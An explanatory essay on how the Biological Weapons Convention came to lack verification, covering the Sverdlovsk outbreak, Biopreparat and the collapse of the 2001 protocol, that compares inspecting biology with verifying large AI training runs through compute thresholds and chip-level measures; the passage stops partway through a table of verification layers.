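# The Biological Weapons Convention's missing verification as a precedent for AI agreements

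## The 1972 treaty, its voluntary declarations and the Soviet violation

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Writers on AI governance cite it because its members have no agreed way to check one another's compliance, and because the Soviet Union, one of its founders, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member. They disagree about whether an international AI agreement would have the same weakness, since inspectors might be able to track the computing power used to train AI models.

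The BWC has no agreed verification procedures, through which the parties, or a body acting for them, would gather evidence and judge whether a state is complying. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has such procedures, and an organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to chemical plants. The BWC's 189 parties pay for a small secretariat inside the UN's Geneva office, the Implementation Support Unit, which had three staff until a 2022 conference added a fourth.

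### What the treaty bans

Article I forbids a state to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. Because the article bans agents by purpose and doesn't list them, a vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a freezer of anthrax bacteria that would be unlawful in a bomb factory. A state may also grow some to test masks or detectors, because "protective" work includes defence against biological attack. The article also forbids weapons and equipment for delivering the agents.

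The treaty's wording is broad enough to cover organisms that nobody could make in 1972. But it sets no thresholds, so finding a dangerous agent in a laboratory does little to show whether the treaty has been violated. Someone still has to judge how much of the agent there is and what it is for.

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), lists the treaty's other main duties. Parties must destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use, must not help anyone else acquire them, and must enforce the ban at home, all without hampering peaceful biology.

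A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it under Article V, directly or in a wider meeting, and both must try to solve the problem. It can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and every party has promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. The five permanent members all belong to the treaty, and any of them can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Its proposal for an investigation won two of the Council's fifteen votes.

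### Why the drafters left out inspection

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their possession. Several European countries developed them in the 1930s and 1940s, as Lele (2025) recounts in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, and Japan used them against China. In 1968 Britain proposed to the disarmament committee in Geneva a complete ban on biological weapons, separate from any agreement on chemical ones. British officials said from the start that verification was not technically possible, because the same cultures and equipment served medicine and war, but they thought an unverified ban was better than none. Their 1969 draft still provided for the UN Secretary-General to investigate if a state complained that someone had used the weapons.

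In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States and ordered its stocks destroyed, without asking for anything in return. His administration saw little military use in them because they act slowly and depend on the weather, and because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Lele cites Leon Fox, an American army doctor who had already questioned in the 1930s whether bacteria would make practical weapons. Since the United States had already given up its biological weapons and did not expect a violator to gain much, it had little reason to delay a treaty over inspection.

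The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection throughout the arms talks of the period, treating it as a cover for spying. It also opposed separating biological from chemical weapons until March 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the text between themselves and left out the Secretary-General's investigation. Only Britain had a technical reason for omitting verification, while the Americans thought they could do without it and the Soviets did not want it.

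### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published a short report that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the dispute that followed through declassified American documents. Intelligence analysts went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. The Soviet news agency Tass responded in March 1980 with an article titled "A Germ of Lying". Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

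Anthrax was endemic in the region, so the explanation could have been true. The United States raised the case with Moscow, as Article V provides, and got the same answer. It never took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Some Western scientists doubted the American version too. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on these weapons, to look at its evidence, and he found it weak. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, and attributed 79 to eating contaminated meat and 17 to skin contact. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He also kept asking for permission to visit the city, which was closed to foreigners.

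Meselson visited Sverdlovsk in 1992, and the visit changed his mind. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, began with a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families. They compared it with gravestones, hospital lists, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and interviews with relatives. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors.

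The team then worked out where the victims had been during the day in the first week of April. It knew where 66 of the patients lived and worked. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip during the day, and three more lived in it. The strip was about four kilometres long and ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Nine patients had at first looked like exceptions because they lived and normally worked elsewhere. Five of them were reservists who had attended classes at the army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, which narrowed down the time of exposure.

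Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport weather records supplied the date, because the wind blew along that line from four in the morning until seven in the evening on 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from the military site.

This ruled out the meat story but did not by itself prove a breach of the treaty. Wampler and Blanton report that Meselson put the release at between a few milligrams and a gram. That left open the possibility of defensive research, which Article I allows. American weapons specialists thought that pounds of anthrax must have escaped. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the Soviet programme, agreed with them and said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline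 that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Fifteen years after the event, with the place and the day established, experts still disagreed about the quantity and purpose of the anthrax, which determine whether the treaty prohibits it.

### Biopreparat and the failed visits

Compound 19 belonged to the army, but much of the programme's growth after 1972 took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that the Soviet government set up within about two years of signing the BWC. Officially, it made vaccines and other medicines. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and its scientists worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, took over anthrax production after the Sverdlovsk accident. Wampler and Blanton give its estimated capacity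 as 300 tons of spores in 220 days. No peaceful purpose could justify that quantity, but American officials did not see the plant until 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent.

Western governments learned the programme's size from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibekov, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. Their accounts showed that the Reagan administration's charges during the 1980s, which Moscow had rejected, had understated the programme.

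The official admission came from Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, who had been Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that an accident at a weapons site had caused the outbreak, and he repeated this in public in May. Yeltsin said he had believed that the authorities scrapped the Sverdlovsk production line after the outbreak, but that they had actually moved it to another region.

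By then the three governments had already tried visiting one another's laboratories. An American and British team toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, where the hosts denied any offensive work, and a Soviet team visited American sites that December. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia formally agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites, with reciprocal visits to military sites to follow.

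The first part took place in 1993 and 1994. American and British experts saw more of Biopreparat, and Russian experts visited sites in the West, including plants owned by private drug companies. The military part never started. Russia would not open its army laboratories on terms the other two countries accepted, and it pressed for wider access in return. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s.

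Compound 19 remained closed to Western inspectors, and the old denials resumed. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official in the Russian defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, said the compound had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He added that his own computer analysis pointed to sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute.

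### The yearly declarations

In 1986, with the Sverdlovsk dispute unresolved, the BWC's parties agreed to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists the four original subjects: high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. A conference in 1991 added national biodefence programmes, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. In 2006 the parties moved the system online and handed it to the new support unit. In 2011 they simplified the forms and dropped form D, which covered scientific contacts.

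A complete report now has six parts:

- A: high-containment laboratories and biodefence research
- B: outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern
- C: policy on publishing research
- E: laws and regulations
- F: past offensive and defensive programmes
- G: plants that make vaccines

Reports are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Review conferences urge every party to file, but a state that does not file faces no penalty.

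No one checks what states write in their confidence-building measure (CBM) reports. The support unit collects and distributes the reports but has no mandate to analyse them or judge whether they are true. Before 2006, UN staff could not ask states for missing reports. They compiled those they received, untranslated, into a volume that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in six languages. Feakes wrote as head of the unit in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

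Governments could compare the reports themselves, but few do. At a 2024 workshop, the unit polled about 60 of the officials who handle BWC business for their countries. Only 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 59% hardly ever or never did, according to results Feakes presented in Geneva the following August (United Nations, 2025). The sample was not representative, but officials who travel to Geneva for a BWC workshop are probably more interested than most.

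Participation has grown slowly. Feakes counts 17 reports in 1987, 52 in 1996, 35 in 2003 and 94 in 2021, the first year in which more than half of the parties filed. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024. By 12 September 2025, parties had filed 108 for that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected a new record.

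Regular reporting is much rarer than these totals suggest. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) finds that 136 of the 189 parties had filed at least once since 2020, but only 60 had done so every year. Another 35 had never filed, down from 62 in 2020. It attributes the gaps mostly to thin staffing and paperwork, not to political resistance. Officials trained by the support unit say much the same, and some add that they have no legal power to demand the information from other ministries. However, states that don't file have told the unit little about why, so this explanation rests largely on accounts from those that take part.

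Most states that submit reports also keep them from the public. Restricted reports are open to every other BWC party but closed to outside researchers. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites the support unit's annual report for 2025, in which 113 states had submitted reports and 74 had restricted them. Only 39 of about 189 parties, or roughly one in five, had therefore made their reports public. (The unit's figure for 2024 was also 113, so the count may be from that year. The restricted share was the same, 65%, in August 2025.) In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues name restricted access as one of the system's main weaknesses, along with low participation, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis.

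The parties are still negotiating over the system. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes talks in August 2026 at which Russia pressed the other parties to consider its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad.

According to Feakes, Russia is one of only nine states, along with the United States and Britain, that have reported every year since 1987. The Soviet Union therefore filed reports from the first round, while Biopreparat was operating, and they did not mention an offensive programme. No form covered such programmes until the 1991 revision added form F. Russia first had to complete it in 1992, the year of Yeltsin's admission, and acknowledged an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992, including 17 years after the treaty took effect. American and British officials considered the account incomplete. The US State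 Department has continued to say in its compliance reports that Russia's later declarations do not show whether it ever fully dismantled the programme.

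## The verification protocol and its collapse

Yeltsin's admission in 1992 came while the BWC's parties were already studying whether they could add inspections to the treaty. The Gulf War of 1991 had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, and diplomats were close to finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provided for inspectors. At the BWC review conference later in 1991, several governments proposed negotiations on a similar system for biology. The United States blocked them, arguing that verifying the BWC would be extraordinarily difficult and that no international body could do it, as Ward (2004) recounts in *The BWC Protocol*. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks. The parties compromised on a technical study by a group of government experts known as VEREX.

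### The VEREX study

VEREX was mandated to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", so its members could assess what a measure might detect but not whether governments ought to accept it. They evaluated 21 measures. Twelve did not require entering a site. These included declarations, surveys of scientific publications, data on equipment transfers, satellite and aircraft imagery, and sampling around the site. The other nine took place on site and included interviews, visual inspection, record audits, sampling, medical examination of staff, and continuous monitoring by instruments or resident personnel.

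Satellite imagery, sampling and audits all leave gaps. Satellite photographs of a suspicious building cannot show what is growing inside it. Sampling can identify anthrax but not its purpose. An audit might show that a vaccine plant buys far more growth medium than its output requires, but only if the plant's records are accurate.

VEREX reported in September 1993 that combinations of measures would strengthen the treaty. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) says the group also acknowledged technical shortcomings, including equipment still in development or not yet on the market. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive". The report left open the main question of whether the measures were likely to find a hidden programme, since a measure can strengthen a treaty and still have little chance of finding one.

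A change in American policy allowed negotiations to start. The Clinton administration also doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the BWC, but it thought a weaker agreement might still deter violations. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

### How the protocol would have worked

Every year, each state would have declared the sites most relevant to the treaty, including biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, large producers of vaccines and other biological products, and places that worked with listed dangerous agents. Much of this overlapped with the voluntary CBM reports, but the protocol would have made the declarations compulsory and created an organisation to follow them up. A conference of all the parties would have overseen the organisation, a smaller Executive Council would have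 made decisions between meetings, and a technical staff would have visited sites.

The staff would have picked some declared sites at random for "transparency visits". The American delegation accepted these visits as a way to make biology more open, but not as a check on whether declarations were true. Any site could also have asked for an assistance visit, for example to get advice on safety or training.

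If a declaration looked incomplete or seemed to omit a site, other parties could ask for an explanation. This clarification procedure could lead to a visit. A state that suspected a serious violation could request an investigation, and the Executive Council would decide whether it went ahead. The draft let investigators examine a suspect facility, the scene of an alleged attack, or a suspicious outbreak of disease. Hosts could shield secrets unrelated to compliance, an arrangement called managed access.

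The protocol's American supporters wanted these measures to make a cheating state unsure that it could stay hidden. The measures could not prove a state innocent, and supporters did not expect them to. A government that put a weapons programme in a declared plant would need a cover story that could convince visiting specialists. If it used an undeclared site, failing to declare the site could itself be a violation, and a defector or a satellite photograph might give other states grounds to demand an investigation.

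After the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1979, the United States could only put questions to Moscow. Under the draft protocol, it could have requested an investigation while patients were still in hospital. Throughout the talks, Russian negotiators opposed investigating outbreaks. When the Americans cited Sverdlovsk as a case that the Russian proposals would exclude, the Russian delegation repeated the story about tainted meat, despite Yeltsin's admission.

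### The end of the talks

The Ad Hoc Group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked disputed wording. A draft on declarations attached to the group's report that spring even had brackets around "verification" in "verification protocol" (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). The last rolling text ran to 343 pages, in which Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing ones.

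On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, introduced a 218-page compromise without brackets, known as the "composite text". He hoped the parties would agree on it before that year's review conference. Chairmen had used the same method to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty banning nuclear tests.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol on 25 July. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), a US government release, reproduces his speech. Mahley said the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He added that no modification could fix its mechanisms, so Tóth could not meet the American objections by amending the draft.

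Mahley began his case on verification by contrasting biology with chemistry. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are limited in number and recognisable, because the materials are toxic and corrosive. An international body can list them all and visit them regularly, and an unlisted one arouses suspicion. But almost any sizeable biological facility could make weapons under some conditions. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and they changed constantly.

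The protocol could cover only a fraction of the relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit only a sample of that fraction. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely to cheat. He denied that such a system would deter anyone. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful or complete information.

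Mahley said the United States had more to lose than any other participant because it had the most extensive biodefence programme. He gave no examples of what a declaration might reveal, but an attacker could use a list of the diseases a laboratory is preparing for to work out which ones it has neglected. He argued that narrower declarations would protect such secrets but give a cheater more places to hide. On business secrets, he said that even a plant's capacity or layout could help a competitor.

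Three British specialists, Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, replied that August in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. Pearson had run Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down. They argued that the United States had judged the measures one by one, although the protocol's effect would come from using them together. They said it should have compared that combined effect with a treaty that had no such measures. They also disputed the claim that facilities would be chosen at random, since the draft selected them for their relevance to the treaty, and pointed out that the host would control what visitors saw of its biodefence work.

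Their reply on verification is convincing for programmes as large as Biopreparat, since the Soviet Union would have had to declare or conceal many of its sites, but it is weaker for small ones. Ward notes that equipment in a single room could grow enough of a pathogen for a devastating attack, and that a state could take over a legitimate plant at the last moment, leaving no stockpile for inspectors to find. Random visits would do little about either. Investigations might help, but only after governments had learned from another source where to look.

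The biodefence objection is harder to judge, because Mahley did not say which provisions would expose which secrets. He did acknowledge that the composite text included several protections the United States had demanded. The rebuttal shows that a host could limit what it revealed during a visit, but Mahley was also worried about the declarations, and managed access would not protect the information in them.

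### Who was responsible

Many delegations blamed the United States for the collapse. Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, and traces the problem to the 1994 mandate. Besides compliance and CBMs, the mandate covered two subjects that other countries had demanded as a condition of their consent. Russia wanted definitions of the treaty's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, wanted measures to carry out Article X, in which the parties promise to share peaceful biology. Because the negotiating group worked by consensus, any member could hold up inspections until it got what it wanted on other subjects.

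Russia proposed threshold quantities of pathogens, below which a facility would count as compliant. This would have undone the general purpose criterion, because a state could have kept a small amount of anthrax for a weapon and stayed within the limit. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty because it did not know what the treaty's words meant. Russia also wanted challenge investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it has a veto. It later proposed a long review process that excluded evidence from defectors, who had been the West's main source on Biopreparat.

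The dispute over Article X was mostly about trade. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted the protocol to abolish the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mainly Western governments coordinate controls on exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. A state that refused an export would have had to defend its decision before a panel of experts, and perhaps reveal its intelligence sources. Developing countries also wanted assistance visits to take priority over random ones, so enough requests for assistance in a given year would have eliminated random visits.

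Tóth's composite text left out most of these demands, and the countries that had made them objected at once. On 4 May 2001, almost three months before Mahley spoke, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka issued a joint statement calling for talks to resume based on the rolling text. Pakistan also wanted states to be able to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. Ward concludes that the composite text already had no chance of adoption, and that the West would have had to choose between a harmful protocol and none.

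Ward had an interest in clearing the American delegation, but he cites the group's own working papers for many of the demands, and Revill and colleagues quote the same joint statement. His prediction is less certain than his evidence. He acknowledges that China and some of the same developing countries attacked the chairman's text in the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban talks, won concessions and let the treaties go ahead, but he thinks the opposition in 2001 was too broad for that to happen again. But the seven countries had asked for more negotiation, and the United States withdrew before anyone had to decide whether to veto a final text.

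Western governments had also lost confidence in what they were negotiating. *Back to the Future*, by Revill, Borrie and Lennane, says that by 2001 most of them had given up the word "verification" and spoke of "enhancing confidence" in compliance. Borrie and Lennane had taken part in the talks as diplomats for New Zealand and Australia. Some other major powers partly shared the American worries. The European Union wanted a system close to the one for chemical weapons, while officials in Washington fought over whether to copy that system or build something much smaller. Ward admits that these divisions left the West unable to mount a common defence against the Russian and Iranian proposals.

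The United States ended the negotiation, but the other parties were probably not ready to sign the protocol either. The US rejection made it easy for them to avoid saying what they would have accepted.

### Geneva since 2001

In December 2001, on the last day of the review conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The other parties had not expected this, and the conference suspended its work for a year. When it resumed in 2002, it agreed only to hold annual meetings on selected topics, without negotiating new obligations. The mandate formally remained in force, and Ward noted in 2004 that the group still existed legally, although it had not met since August 2001.

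The annual meetings continued for two decades, supported from 2007 by the Implementation Support Unit. Non-Aligned countries regularly called for negotiations on a binding protocol to resume. The 2016 review conference could not agree even on a programme for the next round of meetings and left the decision to the 2017 meeting.

The deadlock eased after 2021, when the United States proposed a working group to look at measures that might "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events reported. The 2022 review conference set one up, with 60 working days over four years to agree on recommendations in seven areas, one of which is compliance and verification. It also works by consensus, and it missed its target of finishing in 2025. That December, Russian objections to the agenda cut the parties' annual meeting from three days to one.

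By February 2026 the delegations agreed that the next review conference, due in 2027, should create a separate open-ended group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations insisted that only binding measures could be effective, while others wanted to leave room for voluntary ones. The United States wanted the new group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, in some cases including cooperation under Article X.

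Much of this was less contentious by the end of the August session. A Dutch facilitator offered wording based on Article I that would let the new group discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment for delivering them. Delegations accepted almost all of it. The support unit calculated that they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the whole draft report. This agreement is provisional and lapses if the full report fails. CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Export controls, which had divided the Ad Hoc Group, were still among the hardest subjects.

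Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Agreement on the draft would give the parties another group to discuss verification, but would not directly create a way to verify compliance. In 1994, by contrast, they had agreed to negotiate a binding text.

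### The "AI verification system"

The United States appeared to reverse its position on 23 September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can ...". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw "a meaningful opportunity" for people who wanted a stronger treaty. The White House published no plan. In a statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee a month later, the United States (2025) referred more loosely to a "suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation.

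American officials explained the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their CBM reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a longtime observer of BWC meetings, notes that DiNanno addressed verification measures themselves only in his last paragraph and did not connect them to AI there. The other speakers hardly mentioned verification, and the panel sidestepped a question about how to establish that the AI was reliable.

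Software that translated and compared CBM reports might help, since few officials read other countries' reports. But it could only analyze what governments chose to report, and it would give no one the right to enter a laboratory. Revill and colleagues argued in 2022 that even the best verification technology would be of little use until states agreed on when and how to apply it, which the Ad Hoc Group had failed to settle.

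The United States submitted no working paper on the system to the December 2025 meetings. CBW Events' daily reports from the working group's February and August 2026 sessions record American positions on the scope of the new compliance group and on the words "legally-binding", but no American proposal for AI verification.

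## Inspecting biology and inspecting AI computing

When the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it complained that inspections would find too little and reveal too much. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use these two problems to explain arms control in general. They argue that some weapons are harder to limit because inspectors need to see more, and will learn more about other things while they look. Volpe applies the idea to biology in a chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit.

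### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Distinguishability also depends on whether both versions are made on the same production line, whether armies keep theirs in distinctive places, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating.

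Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. When integration is high, an inspector checking one weapon can also learn about many others, or about unrelated commercial products. The amount of monitoring an agreement needs depends on distinguishability, and integration determines how much that monitoring reveals.

Arms control is easiest when a technology is distinctive and has few uses, as was true of long-range missiles from about 1970. Talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964. At that time, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. Over the following years, the Soviet Union moved its missiles into silos, while its space rockets grew larger and still took off from well-known pads. Once American analysts could tell the rockets from the missiles, the United States stopped asking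 for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

Nuclear fuel production has few uses, but it is hard to classify as civilian or military because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Inspectors therefore have to go inside, and states accept this partly because inspecting an enrichment plant reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Warships are easy to recognise, but a visit to a shipyard could expose a great deal about the rest of a navy. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, and governments relied on their own intelligence to check compliance.

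Anti-satellite weapons pose both difficulties. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s satellites served ordinary military units and many businesses. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on these weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed.

To test the framework, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have turned into a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24, some of which changed category over time, and wrote 29 case studies. Five cases were hard to distinguish and widely integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone". These were cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The BWC was the only arms control agreement they found among these five cases.

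Vaynman and Volpe count the BWC as further support for the framework because it has no verification. That reading is generous, since states did manage to ban biological weapons. The case supports a claim about verified agreements but provides little evidence about agreements in general. Five cases is also a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics and the balance of power also affect the outcome.

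### A vaccine plant and an AI model

A fermenter is a steel tank in which microbes grow in a nutrient broth. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who finds a clean fermenter in a vaccine plant learns almost nothing about compliance. To judge what the plant has been making, the inspector would need to know which organisms it grew, how much broth it bought and what came out of the tank. That information would also reveal the production process, which the company wants to keep from competitors.

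Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, told a House subcommittee in July 2001 that a militarily useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, while a comparable biological one takes pounds. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), along with a reply from James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador who had worked on the BWC. Leonard accepted that biology was much harder to verify, but pointed out that inspectors verify nuclear and chemical treaties reasonably well, even though those fields are also dual-use and their treaties also depend on judging intent.

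Leonard's best evidence came from Iraq, where UN inspectors in the 1990s discovered far more material for growing microbes than the country could explain. Iraqi officials gave the implausible explanation that someone had accidentally added a zero to the purchase order. But the inspectors were working in a defeated country, under powers that no BWC member has offered to accept.

Volpe's chapter also shows how biology became more integrated after the treaty opened for signature in 1972. Scientists developed a practical method of genetic engineering in 1973, and American regulators approved the first drug made this way in 1982. By 2000 they had approved more than 125. The Ad Hoc Group was therefore trying to inspect an industry with many more companies and secrets than the one the treaty's drafters had known.

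Volpe puts AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, in the dead zone too. The same model can summarise legal contracts or intelligence reports, and an observer outside the data centre cannot tell which it is doing. However, AI was not one of the 24 technologies in the study, which left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only support weapons. Volpe's classification of AI is therefore a forecast.

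The forecast also depends on what an agreement limits. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to separate military models from civilian ones, whereas a rule that states must declare every training run above a certain size would only require them to establish the size. Volpe suggests regulating a narrow, recognisable part of a dead-zone technology. His example is the 1987 export controls on drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Governments could identify those drones easily, but smaller ones took over the market, and by 2012 the rules covered only 7% of drone systems. A threshold for AI training could become outdated in the same way.

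### What a large training run looks like

Daley, who is chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a fixed amount of computation. Suppose the threshold were 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Large runs typically achieve around 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would therefore take:

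10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A company that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts.

Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, so about 13,000 could do the same work in less space. But the largest projects have also grown. Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A 100-day run on 200,000 H100s would perform about 7 × 10^26 operations, seven times the threshold.

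An installation of this size is much easier to find than Lacey's pounds of bacteria. It needs a large power supply, cooling equipment, and chips with fast connections between them. The chips come from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors could in principle count them as they leave the factory. Biology has no equivalent, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of anthrax from a single vial.

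Counting a data centre's chips and megawatts does not reveal what its computing is for, since the same data centre could train a medical model one month and a military one the next. Power readings may help distinguish training a model from running one, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of training.

The amount of computation also does not stay a reliable guide to what a model can do. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given model to a third, a run that once took 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^25, fit on fewer than 10,000 H100s and fall below the threshold. Models can also gain abilities by using more computation on each answer, with no new training run to declare. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit on computation will work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced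 systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later require little computation.

Developers can also spread a single project over many sites. Inspectors would then have to combine records from several companies or countries to see that the sites were connected. Baker and colleagues expect this to become harder as methods for dispersed training improve.

### The proposals for compute verification

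Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, say an inspector must establish four things: that declared computing took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large computing jobs, and that no large data centres are hidden. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four.

| Layer | What it would show an inspector | Main gap in early 2025 |
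|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips ran | Features secure enough to resist a state that owns the chips |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | Suitable taps and a proven way to analyse the traffic |
| Sensors for power use and other physical signals | Whether the chips did more work than declared | Accurate predictions of what declared work should look like |
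| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees choose to report | Evidence of how well they would work against a state |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies and accidental disclosures | A reliable way to detect rehearsed lies |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Evidence that other parties can check |

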